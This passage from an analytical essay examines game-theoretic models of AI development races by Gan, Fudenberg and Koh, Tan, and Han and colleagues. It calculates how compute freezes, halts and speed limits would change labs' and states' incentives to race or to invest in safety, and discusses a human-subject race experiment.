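The model also assumes that players buy all their compute at the new price. But a lab with its own data centres or a long fixed-price contract would hardly be affected by a price rise at first, while a rival that rented chips from month to month would have to cut back. The price rise would therefore work like a discount for the first lab. In the model, a small discount for one player can make a disaster more likely. If the discount is very large, the player's rivals can barely compete, so it can choose to be safe.

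### Safety research that needs chips

Some of labs' safety work needs a lot of computing power. The AI Futures Project distinguishes research done in advance from protections that use compute whenever a system runs, such as monitoring by other AI systems. A shortage slows the research and means labs give up more to run the protections, because chips used for monitoring can't be used to serve customers or do research.

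Gan's models largely leave this effect out. In them, half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab can learn by studying systems it has already released. The other half depends on the *share* of compute that goes to safety, so it continues at the same pace when total compute stops growing. Gan lists this as a limitation.

The limitation matters for a compute freeze. The follower in the first table finishes 7.1 months later than it would have done. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning reduces the hazard at its final level of capability by 46 percent. If the half of safety learning that uses compute sped up and slowed down with the stock of chips in the same way as capability research, the reduction would be 26 percent. If all of it did, there would be no reduction, because the lab would reach the finish having done the same amount of safety research as before. (These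 three figures are calculations, and they leave out the danger from existing systems during the extra months.)

A similar result holds in the racing-to-the-precipice model if precautions consist of computation and take no fixed time. Suppose full precautions require another 20 units of research. A lab with *R* units of capability research left and a safety level *s* must then do *R* + 20*s* units to finish. The labs have the same compute, so the one with the lower total finishes first, however long a freeze or halt lasts. The leader is 11.65 units ahead in every case, and at maximum enmity it chooses a safety level of 11.65/20, or 0.58. The changes in its lead in months don't affect its precautions.

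When luck can decide the race, the number of months a lab saves matters again. If two level labs each need 31.65 units of research and one moves one percentage point of its compute from safety to capability research, it normally saves 0.11 months in Gan's model. After a freeze it would save 0.15 months, because the lab has fewer chips at the end of the race and each unit of research takes longer. After a halt it would save only 0.08 months.

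Under the logit rule, saving a month is worth the same in all three cases to labs that are level in the race. The freeze therefore increases the competitive gain from cutting safety research by about a third, and the halt reduces it by about a quarter. If safety research slows along with the chips, the cut reduces safety by no more than it did before the freeze, so a lab has a stronger reason to make it.

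## When safety research continues during the delay

A capability freeze lets safety research continue, while a chip shortage can slow it as much as it slows capability research. After a freeze, developers therefore know more about safety when the race resumes. If they return to their old speed, the race is less dangerous than before, but this knowledge can also change how fast they want to go.

### A safety threshold that keeps rising

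In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the leading firm is above a safety threshold that rises at a constant speed *g*. Each firm can develop at any speed between 0 and 1. Since *g* is also between 0 and 1, a firm can develop faster than the threshold rises, or it can pause and let the threshold catch up.

The hazard is zero while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either firm is above it, both face the hazard, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster occurs, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's capability. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

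In the simplest version, the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. Suppose the firms are level and exactly on it. If both pace, which here means developing at speed *g*, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) without any danger. If both race at speed 1, their profits grow at rate α − β, but they face the hazard. Pacing together is better for them if the hazard is at least as large as the profit growth they give up, which is

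(1 − *g*)(α − β).

A second cutoff applies to a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing to speed *g*, the leader can stay on the threshold and avoid the hazard until the rival catches up. This costs it profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. (The rival's progress reduces the leader's profit by the same amount either way.) The leader gains by slowing down only if the hazard is above

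(1 − *g*)α.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that these cutoffs separate three cases. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between the two, both are equilibria. Above the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not. These results assume that firms respond only to the current capabilities and safety threshold. If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the growing hazard.

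With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A hazard of 0.4 is below both, so the firms race and wouldn't agree to pace even if someone could enforce the agreement. At a discount rate of 3, racing together is worth 0.417 per unit of current profit, and pacing together is worth 0.400. One reason is that a disaster costs these firms only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to pace.

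Between the cutoffs, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is on the threshold and the follower is a little behind. If the follower will pace once it catches up, the leader can slow down, and the race becomes permanently safe. If the follower will keep racing, a leader that slows down gains only a short period of safety and loses the lead. It receives 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately.

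### Progress that rivals cannot see

In their version with a deployment lag, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes profitable, dangerous and visible to the rival only after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds.

The firms can't sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can sustain it at every lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. If the hazard always lies between the two, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a maximum lag. Calculating from the paper's formulas gives a maximum of about 0.35 units of time for the example above with the hazard raised to 0.8. A cheating firm could gain a lead of about 0.17 in that time. With any longer lag, the lead would be large enough to make cheating worthwhile despite the race that follows.

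Outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag. A long enough development freeze would also help for a while. If the firms kept releasing systems they had already built, neither would have any hidden progress left after *L* units of time. But the lag would return as soon as development resumed, so the freeze would not make pacing easier to sustain afterwards.

### What a temporary freeze changes

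Fudenberg and Koh don't study delays from outside the race, so the results in this part and the next come from applying their formulas to such delays. A capability freeze of length *d* brings the firms closer to the threshold by *gd*, because the threshold keeps rising while their capabilities stay fixed. The freeze doesn't change α, β, *g* or the hazard at a given distance, so both cutoffs stay the same.

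At a hazard of 0.4, the firms resume racing when the freeze ends. If they were on the threshold when it began, they end it *gd* below the threshold and take another *gd*/(1 − *g*) units of time to return to it. The safe period, including the freeze, is *d*/(1 − *g*). With *g* = 0.5, a one-year freeze postpones the danger by two years, but the race afterwards is just as dangerous as it would have been without the freeze.

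A freeze can have a permanent effect at a hazard of 0.8, where pacing is possible. Firms that intend to pace will stop and wait for safety only if they are close enough to the threshold. With a discount rate of 3, firms that are level with each other wait if they are up to about 0.049 above it. At 0.1 above it they race, because waiting would mean 0.2 units of time without growth while the hazard remained.

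A freeze of 0.12 units of time would bring these firms from 0.1 to 0.04 above the threshold. They would then choose to stay paused for another 0.08 until safety caught up, and pace from then on. The chance of a disaster over the whole wait is about 15 percent, and afterwards it is zero. Without the freeze, they would race forever at a hazard of 0.8, so an eventual disaster would be certain. A freeze of only 0.08 would leave them at 0.06, which is too far away, so they would resume racing.

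The longer freeze works only if each firm expects the other to pace. At a hazard of 0.8, racing is also an equilibrium, so firms that expect each other to race will race however close the threshold is.

In the pacing equilibrium, a leader far above the threshold races forever, while one closer to it may pause and let its rival catch up. A freeze that hits both firms equally doesn't change the gap between them, but it can bring the leader close enough to the threshold to pause.

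### What a lasting speed limit changes

Suppose instead that an outside event permanently limits both firms to a speed *v*, which is below 1 but above *g*. Measuring capability in units of *v* turns this into the original model, with a top speed of 1, a safety speed of *g*/*v*, and profit rates of α*v* and β*v*. The cutoffs become

(*v* − *g*)(α − β) and (*v* − *g*)α.

A speed limit reduces the extra profit growth from racing, so a smaller hazard is enough to make pacing worthwhile. The following results use the same example with a hazard of 0.4:

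| Speed limit | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no limit) | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only | None |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Racing and pacing | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing only | Any |

Under a speed limit of 0.8, the firms may still race at the limit. Under a limit of 0.6, they voluntarily slow to 0.5, the speed of safety progress. If the limit ends, the old cutoffs return and the firms start racing again.

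An electricity shortage might slow safety research too. If both the top speed and safety progress fall to 60 percent of their old values, *v* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.3, so the cutoffs are 0.3 and 0.6. Pacing becomes possible, but racing remains an equilibrium. The slowdown still helps because the hazard builds up over time, and racing now brings less profit growth over the same period.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the full hazard appears as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, pacing without a speed limit in the same example requires it to rise by at least 2.9 per unit of distance. A speed limit lowers that requirement, but never below 2.5, however close the limit is to *g*. Firms that are only slightly faster than safety progress move away from the threshold so slowly that they face little danger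 for a long time. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that, with a steadily rising hazard, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, all the danger comes from having systems that are too far ahead of safety. Gan's model of risk ceilings also includes danger from the act of building a stronger system. *State hazard* is the danger per month of having systems of a given capability in use. *Step hazard* is the danger per unit of capability gained, since nobody yet knows the properties of the next system. The two combine as

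hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × exp(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each unit of *S* reduces both kinds of danger by the same proportion, for all later systems.

Without learning, a delay adds state hazard and removes none of the step hazard. Suppose a race carries a hazard of 0.4 from each source, or 0.8 in total. A total hazard of *H* means a disaster probability of 1 − exp(−*H*), which here is 55 percent. At half speed, the state hazard doubles to 0.8 and the step hazard stays at 0.4, so the probability rises to 70 percent. In Gan's model of competing labs, without learning, neither the racing labs nor someone setting a common rule for all of them would choose to slow down.

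How much state hazard a complete halt adds depends on when it happens. In Gan's scenario, the hazard from existing systems rises from about 0.002 a month at the start of the 18-month race to about 0.6 a month at the end. A one-month halt just before the finish would bring a 45 percent chance of disaster during that month.

Learning can outweigh this exposure. At the usual level of safety research, each month removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard in Gan's scenario. A short halt reduces the total danger if this saving is larger than the state hazard that the halt adds. By Gan's formulas, that is true for a halt that begins before about month 16. After that, existing systems are so dangerous, and so little of the race is left to protect, that a halt makes a disaster more likely. (This calculation assumes that chip growth stops during the halt and that labs then resume their old speed.)

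### Labs that speed up after learning

A full year of learning before the race adds 1.03 units of safety knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by 0.36. If the three labs in Gan's main example kept their old speed, the disaster probability would fall from 75 to 39 percent.

After the freeze, labs wouldn't keep splitting their compute evenly between capability and safety research. A racing lab still accepts another month of delay only if that month would lower the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Before the freeze, a month's delay lowers it by exactly that much when labs split their compute evenly. After a year of learning, every later hazard is 36 percent as large, so the same delay lowers the total by only 2.9 points. The labs therefore speed up until they reach the model's limit, with 95 percent of their compute in capability research and 5 percent in safety.

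In Gan's results, labs at that limit without any extra learning have an 81.4 percent probability of disaster, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.68. Multiplying that hazard by 0.36 gives about 0.60, so the freeze lowers the probability of disaster to about 45 percent rather than 39 percent.

Gan doesn't apply an outside freeze to competing labs. The following disaster probabilities come from repeating the calculation with Gan's numbers for freezes of different lengths:

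| Length of freeze | Labs keep their old speed | Labs choose a new speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 72% | 77% |
| 3 months | 66% | 73% |
| 6 months | 56% | 63% |
| 12 months | 39% | 45% |

A one-month freeze makes this race more dangerous. The labs raise the share of compute they devote to capability research from 50 to about 80 percent, and the extra danger outweighs a month of learning. They speed up this much because the benefit of another month's delay hardly changes with speed, rising only from 8.3 points when labs use half their compute to about 9.2 at top speed, so a small loss of that benefit leads to a large increase in speed. Once the labs reach top speed, they can't offset any more learning, and a freeze longer than about 2.3 months makes the race safer overall.

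The table leaves out the danger from existing systems during the freeze, which would add about one percentage point in the 12-month case. It also assumes that chip growth stops during the freeze.

The 39 percent figure depends on an assumption about how effective a year of safety research would be, so it isn't evidence of that effectiveness. The AI Futures Project judged that a regime of outside risk assessments would reduce the disaster probability from 75 to 40 percent. Gan assigned that reduction to a 12-month pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match. The calculation can show only how much of this assumed benefit the labs would give back. Gan describes all these numbers as illustrative.

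The pattern is the same if the race begins with a disaster probability of 25 percent instead of 75. With the model refitted by Gan's method, a one-year freeze lowers the probability to 10 percent at the old speed and 12 percent at the new one, while a one-month freeze raises it to about 26 percent.

The model probably exaggerates the speed-up. Its labs gain nothing from serving customers, so they can move all their remaining compute to capability research without losing income. Real labs would give up revenue long before they reached 95 percent. The labs in the model also have a fixed safety share, so they can't use the safety gain in any other way.

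Gan does report a similar response when safety research becomes more productive throughout the race. If labs kept their old speed, a 25 percent increase in productivity would lower the disaster probability to 63 percent. Instead, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the disaster probability ends at 66 percent. Across several such cases, the labs' response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Their incentive to slow down weakens less than after a freeze, because they now learn more from each further month of delay.

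If labs move their capability compute to safety research during the freeze, learning is about 2.16 times as fast under Gan's formula. A year of this research would lower the disaster probability to 14 percent if the labs then work at their old speed and 17 percent if they speed up. If they instead give all their compute to customers during the freeze, learning falls to half its usual rate, and the probabilities are 56 and 63 percent. A freeze that also specifies how labs use their chips could therefore be much more valuable than one that only stops capability work.

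In Gan's model of two countries, lengthening a mutual pause from 24 to 36 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 6.7 percent to 2.3 percent, if both countries keep to it.

Learning makes labs less willing to wait in Gan's model, whereas a freeze can make firms more willing to wait in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The results differ because the two models represent safety progress differently. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms close to the threshold can remove all the danger by waiting slightly longer. In Gan's model, learning shrinks every later danger but never removes it, so each extra month of waiting has less danger left to reduce.

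The model by Fudenberg and Koh can also produce Gan's result. Suppose research during a freeze raises the threshold and also halves the hazard above it, from 0.8 to 0.4. In the earlier example, the hazard would then be below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so firms that had been pacing safely would start to race, and a disaster would become certain in the long run. Whether a freeze encourages restraint could therefore depend on whether researchers find a way to make more capable systems fully safe or a way to make unsafe systems somewhat less dangerous.

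### When a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In the model, two states are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each must decide whether to deploy it before the other does. More time on safety research makes a safe outcome more likely, with diminishing returns. But a larger catastrophe doesn't make either state more cautious, because it would harm both states whichever deployed first.

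Suppose that the AGI is safe with probability *q*, and the first state to deploy it pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *W* if it is safe. If it isn't, both states lose *C*. In the case where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

deploying first: *qW* − (1 − *q*)*C* − *I*,

following: −(1 − *q*)*C*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *qW* is greater than *I*, however large *C* is. Tan calls the range of prizes where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so the *suicide region*. A larger catastrophe widens this range, because it increases the expected loss without affecting the decision. (The value of AGI also fluctuates randomly in the model, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

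An equal delay can enter the model as extra research time for both states. For illustration, let *W* and *C* be 100 and *I* be 10, and let *q* equal 1 − exp(−0.05*t*) after *t* months of safety research. The following figures, calculated from Tan's formulas, compare deployment after 12 months with deployment after a further 12-month delay:

| | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a catastrophe | 55% | 30% |
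| Payoff from deploying first | −20 | 30 |
| Payoff from following | −55 | −30 |
| Smallest prize worth deploying for | 22 | 14 |

In this example, the delay moves the states out of the suicide region. They would deploy with or without the delay, but after it they can expect to gain from deploying. The delay also makes them more eager to deploy, since the advantage of going first rises from 35 to 60. With a prize of 18, neither state would deploy after 12 months, but both would want to after 24, with a 30 percent probability of catastrophe. If the delay also stopped safety research, *q* and every figure in the table would stay the same.

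Tan also considers states that trust their own safety work more than their rival's. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.45 and its rival's with probability 0.38, the advantage of deploying first increases by 0.07 × *C*, or 7 in this example. The state then becomes more eager to deploy as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because it doesn't want its rival to make the decision.

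The cancellation depends on what happens if a state waits. Tan's comparison assumes that the rival then deploys immediately, with the same probability of catastrophe. Under that assumption, waiting doesn't change the risk, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival can wait too, and it has a reason to, since a disaster would also end its profits. The rival's interest in its own survival therefore also protects a firm that pauses. Fudenberg and Koh use this incentive to prove that, under some conditions, firms can guarantee themselves more than the payoff from racing.

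Tan's payoffs give the same result if both states can wait. Suppose each gets zero when neither deploys. After 12 months of research, a state whose rival is waiting would get −20 by deploying, so it waits too. If its rival is about to deploy, it gets −20 by going first and −55 by following, so it goes first. Mutual waiting and a rush to deploy are therefore both equilibria, just as pacing and racing are between the two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Mutual waiting now depends on the size of the catastrophe, *C*. If *C* were 50 instead of 100, a state would gain about 8 by deploying while its rival waited, so mutual waiting would no longer be an equilibrium.

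In this version, the delay also has a drawback, because it can make deploying more attractive than waiting. After 24 months, a state whose rival is waiting can get 30 by deploying, so mutual waiting continues only if the states value it at more than 30. They might, because further research would make a later deployment even safer. Otherwise, the research done during the delay removes the danger that kept them from deploying, much as it does for Gan's labs.

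In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger still matters to a leader whose rival is certain to race. Above the upper cutoff, the leader slows down because the hazard depends on the most advanced system, so the leader can keep the hazard at zero until its rival catches up. The states in Tan's model can't do this, because a single deployment settles the whole outcome at once.

Tan defends the assumption about the rival by distinguishing a race already under way from the choice of whether to start one. Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled that choice for the RAND Corporation in 2025 and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of going first. Tan argues that once a race has begun, each side should expect the other to keep accelerating. This seems reasonable for the last days before a decisive deployment, if one ever happens, but less convincing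 for a race that lasts years, in which developers release many systems and can see whether their rivals have slowed down. A halt that outsiders can verify also interrupts the acceleration that Tan assumes, at least while the halt lasts.

The disagreement matters most if an AI accident causes the delay. Tan predicts that a limited disaster won't restrain the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or by sharing the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the accident could change behaviour without any new law. If it convinced the firms in the earlier example that the hazard was 0.8 instead of 0.4, pacing would become an equilibrium, although the firms would still have to expect each other to pace.

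## Races of many rounds, in theory and in the laboratory

AI developers release a series of systems before anyone wins, and each release earns money and gives rivals something to react to. The Anh Han and his co-authors built a family of models in which companies choose again in every round. The companies copy strategies that have earned others more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. The rules are simple enough that two recent studies had human participants and language models play the game.

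### How the race works

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two companies race to complete *W* development steps. In each round, a company plays either safe or unsafe. Safe play costs *c* and advances the company one step, while unsafe play costs nothing and advances it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. (Here *s* is a speed, not a safety level.) A company that always plays safe therefore needs *W* rounds to finish, and one that always plays unsafe needs *W*/*s*. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which the companies split if they finish together.

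The companies also sell products during the race. In each round, they divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. With the paper's usual values, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, two safe companies each earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 per round, and two unsafe companies each earn 2. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. A company therefore earns more in every round by being unsafe, whatever its rival does.

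Its drawback is a possible setback. A company that always plays unsafe loses all its earnings, including the prize, with probability *p*. A company that plays unsafe half the time faces a risk of *p*/2. The rival keeps its own earnings. (The full model also lets customers discover unsafe play and reject the product for that round. The calculations here leave this out.)

Each of 100 companies follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or *conditionally safe*, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. Occasionally, one company compares its average payoff per round with another's. It adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly companies respond to payoffs. At β = 0.1, a company has a 73 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 more per round. Companies also occasionally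 try a strategy at random.

### Two thresholds in a short race

Suppose first that the prize is so large, and the race so short, that income along the way hardly matters. Two companies that always play safe share the prize after *W* rounds, so each averages *B*/(2*W*) per round. Two that always play unsafe share it after *W*/*s* rounds, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*, so each averages (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*). Safe play is better for both if

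*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

To predict which strategy spreads, Han and colleagues ask which one earns more in a population divided equally between the two. In a large population, that strategy is more likely to take over from the other than the reverse. An always-safe company earns *B*/(2*W*) against a safe rival and, in a short race, almost nothing against an unsafe one. An always-unsafe company earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* against a safe rival, because it wins the whole prize, and (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*) against an unsafe one. Safe play therefore spreads if

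*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*) × 3*sB*/(2*W*), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The 3 appears because an unsafe company wins a total of one and a half prizes against the two kinds of rival, while a safe company wins half a prize.

With *s* = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. If the risk lies between them, the companies would all earn more by playing safe, but imitation leads them to play unsafe. Below 0.33, they play unsafe and earn more that way, and Han and his co-authors conclude that regulation would do harm there. That conclusion counts only the companies' own earnings. The researchers also find the same two thresholds when a setback takes some or all of a safe rival's earnings too, because a safe company that has lost to an unsafe one has no prize left to lose.

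Copying the rival doesn't help a conditionally safe company in a short race. By the time the company sees its rival make an unsafe move, it is already half a step behind, and matching the rival's speed doesn't close the gap.

In a short race, mutual unsafe play is a Nash equilibrium at any risk below 1, because a company that switched to safe play would win nothing. Mutual safe play is also an equilibrium once *p* reaches 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67. (This follows from the same payoffs but isn't in the paper.) When both are equilibria, the Nash analysis doesn't determine which one companies will reach, but imitation favours unsafe play when *p* is between 0.67 and 0.78.

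### When income outweighs the prize

As *W* grows, the prize is spread over more rounds and income per round matters more. In the general case, mutual safe play is better for the companies if

*p* > 1 − (*B* + 2*W*π₁)/(*sB* + 2*W*π₂),

where π₁ is the income per round of two safe companies, here 1, and π₂ that of two unsafe companies, here 2. The following thresholds, calculated from the model's payoffs with *B* = 10,000, also show when each careful strategy spreads at the expense of always playing unsafe:

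| Rounds | Mutual safe play earns more above | Always safe spreads above | Conditionally safe spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The conditional strategy benefits most from a longer race. When the prize is far away, a competitor loses little by falling half a step behind, and copying its rival keeps the rival from getting the larger market share after the first round. At a risk of 0.6, the conditional strategy starts to spread once the race has more than about 2,900 rounds.

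In a very long race, companies can take less risk than would maximize their own payoffs. When the risk is 0.3 and the race lasts a million rounds, the conditional strategy spreads, although each company's average payoff per round would be 1.4 if all played unsafe and only 1 if all played safe. Han and his co-authors would encourage risk-taking in such a race, but the case for doing so weakens if accidents also harm people outside the companies.

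### Longer rounds and extra rounds

An outside event can delay this race by making rounds longer or by increasing the number of rounds needed to finish. Han and colleagues do not study either as a delay, so the following results come from changing the numbers in their formulas.

If a power shortage doubles the length of every round, *W* stays the same, and so do the thresholds if each round still brings the same income. But if companies earn money by the month, each round brings twice the income and twice the cost of precautions, which has nearly the same effect on the thresholds as doubling the number of rounds.

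The number of rounds could double if the technology were harder to develop than everyone expected. Doubling a 100-round race changes each threshold by less than 0.01, but doubling a 1,000-round race lowers the threshold for the conditional strategy from 0.70 to 0.64, so careful play would begin to spread at a risk of 0.65.

Extra rounds don't delay everyone by the same number of months, though. Suppose a race has 24 monthly rounds, and a safe company finishes in 24 months and an unsafe one in 16. Another 12 rounds of work delay the safe company by 12 months and the unsafe one by only 8, so the advantage of unsafe play grows from 8 months to 12.

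A 12-month halt keeps the advantage of unsafe play at 8 months, since a safe company finishes after 36 months and an unsafe one after 28. If companies compare earnings per month instead of per round, the halt makes unsafe play less attractive, because it now gets them to the prize only 1.29 times as fast (36/28). Replacing *s* with 1.29 lowers the short-race thresholds from 0.33 and 0.78 to 0.22 and 0.74. If companies care only about total earnings, an earlier prize is worth no more than a later one, and the halt has no effect.

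Han and his co-authors also acknowledge that *W* could depend on what companies do. Repeated discoveries of unsafe work or a loss of public trust in AI might lengthen the race. A company would then have to consider whether its own carelessness could delay everyone, a possibility the model doesn't cover.

### A slowdown that unsafe play sets off

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to modelling an equal delay. After each round of the race, another is needed with probability ω, so the race lasts an average of *W* = 1/(1 − ω) rounds. The paper also adds a strategy that always plays safe but punishes an unsafe rival by slowing it down, which slows the punisher too. In one case both companies lose the same amount of speed.

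Such a punishment helps even though the unsafe company stays ahead. If each company loses half a step per round, the unsafe company's speed falls from 1.5 to 1 and the safe company's from 1 to 0.5. The unsafe company still wins, but later, so it earns less per round on average. Two safe companies never punish each other, so they finish at the usual time. With *W* = 100, the careful strategy spreads when the risk is above about 0.72, instead of 0.78 without the punishment. If the punishment stops both companies completely, this threshold falls to 0.33, and safe play spreads whenever it is better for the companies as a group.

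An outside event that took half a step per round from every company, whatever it did, would have the opposite effect. Unsafe play would then be twice as fast as safe play instead of one and a half times, and by the short-race formulas the thresholds would rise to 0.50 and 0.83. If the event halved every speed instead, the ratio and the thresholds would stay the same. (The thresholds for an outside event and the figure of 0.72 are calculations from the models' payoffs.)

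So a halt that stops everyone equally can still encourage care if the regulator orders it only after finding unsafe work. Developers need to know the rule in advance, and the regulator has to be able to detect unsafe work. Han and his co-authors warn that strong punishment can also suppress unsafe development when the risk is so low that companies would be better off with unsafe development.

Another variant changes who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated races of 100 and of a million rounds on networks. When each company competed with four neighbours on a grid, the results barely differed from those of a population in which any company could compete with any other. Unsafe play became much less common in both short and long races when a few companies had many competitors and most had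 only a few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected companies. An equal delay wouldn't change these connections unless it drove some companies out of the market.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and Han turned the model into a game. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant.

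In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe without seeing the other's choice. The steps and the income per round were the same as in the example above. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who chose the unsafe option in a third of the rounds under the 60 percent maximum faced a 20 percent risk. The screen showed both players' past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

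Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. Players were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time at both of those maximums, compared with 64 percent at the 10 percent maximum. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task also did not predict how they played the race.

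The difference between the lowest-risk treatment and the others is uncertain. Domingos and Han added this 10 percent treatment after seeing the first results and ran it in a later wave. South Africans made up 69 percent of its players but 23 percent of those in the 60 percent treatment. When the regressions control for nationality and other personal characteristics, the differences between treatments are no longer statistically significant.

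The history of the race predicted choices better. In the most detailed regression, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round raised the odds of unsafe play by about 84 percent for a player who had just played safe and was in an average position. Players who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play unsafe later. In a regression that gives each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe play, the effect of the rival's move was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

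The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. It came from an exploratory analysis and depends on what happened in the previous round. The following changes in the odds of unsafe play come from adding up the published coefficients:

| Previous round | Change in odds for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played safe | −26% |
| Only the rival played unsafe | −8% |
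| Only the player played unsafe | +19% |
| Both played unsafe | +23% |

Only the first figure corresponds to a coefficient that the paper tests by itself (*p* = 0.048). After two safe moves, a player who was further behind was more likely to play unsafe. After both players made unsafe moves, the estimate has the opposite sign. When the regression assumes a single effect for all four situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play.

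One reason is that unsafe moves put players ahead, so people who often play unsafe will tend to lead. This could hide a real fear of falling behind. Domingos and Han warn that their estimates describe associations, not causes. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

### What a longer race would change in the experiment

The experiment's payoffs allow a check on what extra rounds would do. Take first players who can only always play safe or always play unsafe. (Except for the published nine-round thresholds, the figures here are calculations from the payoffs.)

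If the race lasts an average of 18 rounds instead of nine, two safe players each expect 50 + 18 × 1 = 68. A player who switches to unsafe play expects (1 − *p*)(100 + 18 × 2.4) = (1 − *p*) × 143.2, where *p* is the maximum risk. Mutual safe play is an equilibrium when *p* is at least 1 − 68/143.2, or 0.525. Two unsafe players each expect (1 − *p*)(50 + 18 × 2) = (1 − *p*) × 86, and a player who switches to safe play expects 18 × 0.6 = 10.8. Mutual unsafe play stops being an equilibrium when *p* exceeds 1 − 10.8/86, or 0.874.

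A halt is different because nobody can play unsafe while it lasts. If the companies earn nothing during the halt, the calculation doesn't change. But suppose both keep selling existing products, and each earns nine units during the halt that it would lose in a setback. Each company then has more to lose from unsafe play and less need to win.

| | 9 rounds | 18 rounds | 9 rounds and a halt with income |
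|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual safe play pays more than mutual unsafe play above | 0.132 | 0.209 | 0.117 |
| Mutual safe play is an equilibrium from | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.479 |
| Mutual safe play is the only equilibrium above | 0.921 | 0.874 | 0.813 |

Doubling the rounds slightly raises the risk at which mutual safety becomes an equilibrium, because each additional round rewards a player who exploits a safe rival. But it also lowers the risk at which mutual safety becomes the only equilibrium, because a safe player who is going to lose earns more along the way. At the maximum risk of 90 percent, both outcomes are equilibria with nine rounds, but only mutual safety is an equilibrium with 18. The halt with income makes safe play easier to sustain on every measure.

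Real players can change their minds during the race, which weakens mutual safety. Domingos and Han add two conditional strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. Against a player who is always safe, the unsafe starter gains half a step in the first round, plays safe from then on and wins. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, its risk is 10 percent and its expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

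Always playing safe is therefore never an equilibrium in the full game. At the 90 percent maximum, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other. A player using this strategy stays half a step behind an always-unsafe rival and so never risks a setback.

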